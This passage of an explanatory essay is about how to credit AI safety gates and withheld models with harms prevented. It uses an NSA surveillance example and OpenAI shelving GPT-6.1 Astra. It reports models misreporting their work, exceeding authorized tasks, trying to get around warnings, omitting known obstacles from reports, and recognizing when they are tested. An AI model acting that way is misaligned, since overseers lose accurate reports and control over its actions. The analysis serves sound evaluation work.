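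The marginal effect, in the second row, doesn't depend on the order. But the two effects add up to only 32, because either gate alone could have caught another 64 attempts. Those 64 get through only if both gates are removed. A company that read the second row as the total value of its gates might conclude that scrapping both would allow 32 harms, when it would allow 96.

With equal shares, each gate gets credit for half of those 64 attempts, which brings its total to 16 + 32 = 48. The shares add up to the right total, and this is a reasonable way to split a bonus between two teams. But 48 doesn't predict the result of any decision the company could make about its gates.

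The credit a gate deserves for blocking a single attempt depends heavily on its position. The second gate would have caught 64 of the 80 attempts that the first one blocked, so a block by the first gate had only a 20% chance of preventing harm. Every block by the second gate prevented harm, because nothing came after it. The first gate blocked five times as many attempts as the second, but each gate stopped 16 that nothing else would have stopped.

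Real gates probably make some of the same mistakes, especially if developers built them from similar models. In the extreme case, both gates miss the same 20 attempts. Together they prevent 80 harms, but the second gate never blocks anything. Each gate's marginal effect is zero because removing either one alone changes nothing, although removing both would allow all 80 harms. To measure the overlap, the company can run the second gate on everything the first one blocks and record its decisions. This is safe because the attempts stay blocked.

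### The 54 plots

American intelligence agencies once made a similar claim that outsiders were able to examine. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of the National Security Agency's surveillance, its director, Keith Alexander, said that two of its programs had helped disrupt 54 terrorist activities. One program collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the other collected the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. Politicians and journalists often called these 54 plots, but by Alexander's count 12 were cases of material support for terrorism, such as sending money, rather than planned attacks.

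The phone records program had played a part in only 12 of the 54 cases. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified files, reported that it had found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The program had often supplied leads about people investigators already knew, and these leads largely duplicated what the FBI was collecting by other means.

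In one case, the Board thought the program had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. But he wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

The Board was more positive in its July 2014 report on the other program. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, information from that program had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots. The figure of 54 therefore combined cases from a program that often started investigations with cases from one that mostly supplied information the FBI already had.

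The Board couldn't observe what would have happened without the surveillance either. But it could check whether the FBI already had a phone number when the NSA supplied it, so its judgement was much better informed than one based on a list of successes. An outside reviewer could make similar checks for an AI gate if the company provided the blocked commands, the account's permissions and the settings of the other safeguards.

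The examples a company chooses are likely to be its strongest, so if reviewers found most of them unconvincing, its weaker cases would probably do no better.

Rachel Brand, one of the Board's five members, dissented from its recommendation to end the phone records program. She argued that a program could be worth keeping even if it hadn't yet been decisive in stopping an unknown attack. That is a fair point about rare disasters, and it applies equally to a gate against biological weapons. But it concerns future risk and doesn't support a claim about harms already prevented.

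### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can examine thousands of blocked commands, but it seldom withholds a whole model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorized tasks without checking back. People made this decision, not an automated gate, but as with a blocked command, no one can observe what harm, if any, would have followed, because no customer used the model.

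A developer can keep studying a withheld model, which is an advantage over a blocked request. OpenAI could run the withheld model on thousands of realistic tasks in a sandbox and compare it with the model customers already had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting that earlier model's misbehaviour with a simulation based on the company's internal coding traffic.

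In an invented example, OpenAI gives the withheld model and the older model 100,000 tasks each. The withheld model takes an unauthorized action in 300 of them and the older model in 200. If customers would have given the withheld model 50 million similar tasks, releasing it would have led to about 50,000 more unauthorized actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 28,000 to 72,000.

That would be good evidence that the new model was worse at staying within its limits. It wouldn't be a count of prevented harms, because an unauthorized action can be anything from an unwanted web search to a deleted database. A single disaster could also outweigh all the other harms, and 100,000 tasks may be too few to reveal one. There was also no real use to check the forecast against.

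The result also depends on what customers used instead. Shortly after the decision, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* (Digital Trends) reports that the model failed 4.3% of the time in a stress test of computer use, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol still tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of tests designed to measure this. Some customers would have moved to it, some would have stayed with GPT-6 Astra, and others may have chosen a rival's model. Each alternative carries its own risks, which OpenAI would have to subtract from its estimate.

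OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra. Withholding GPT-6.1 spared customers the harm from any of its faults that GPT-6.2 does not share, but only postponed the harm from any that it does.

The early evidence is mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These omissions resemble one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, though the tests may not have measured the same thing. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results will understate the risk in real use.

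GPT-6.2's safety record won't show how GPT-6.1, its scrapped predecessor, would have behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. If GPT-6.2 causes few incidents, OpenAI may have fixed the faults, or GPT-6.1 might have caused few incidents too. Running both models on the same recorded tasks would help distinguish these explanations, at least for those kinds of task.
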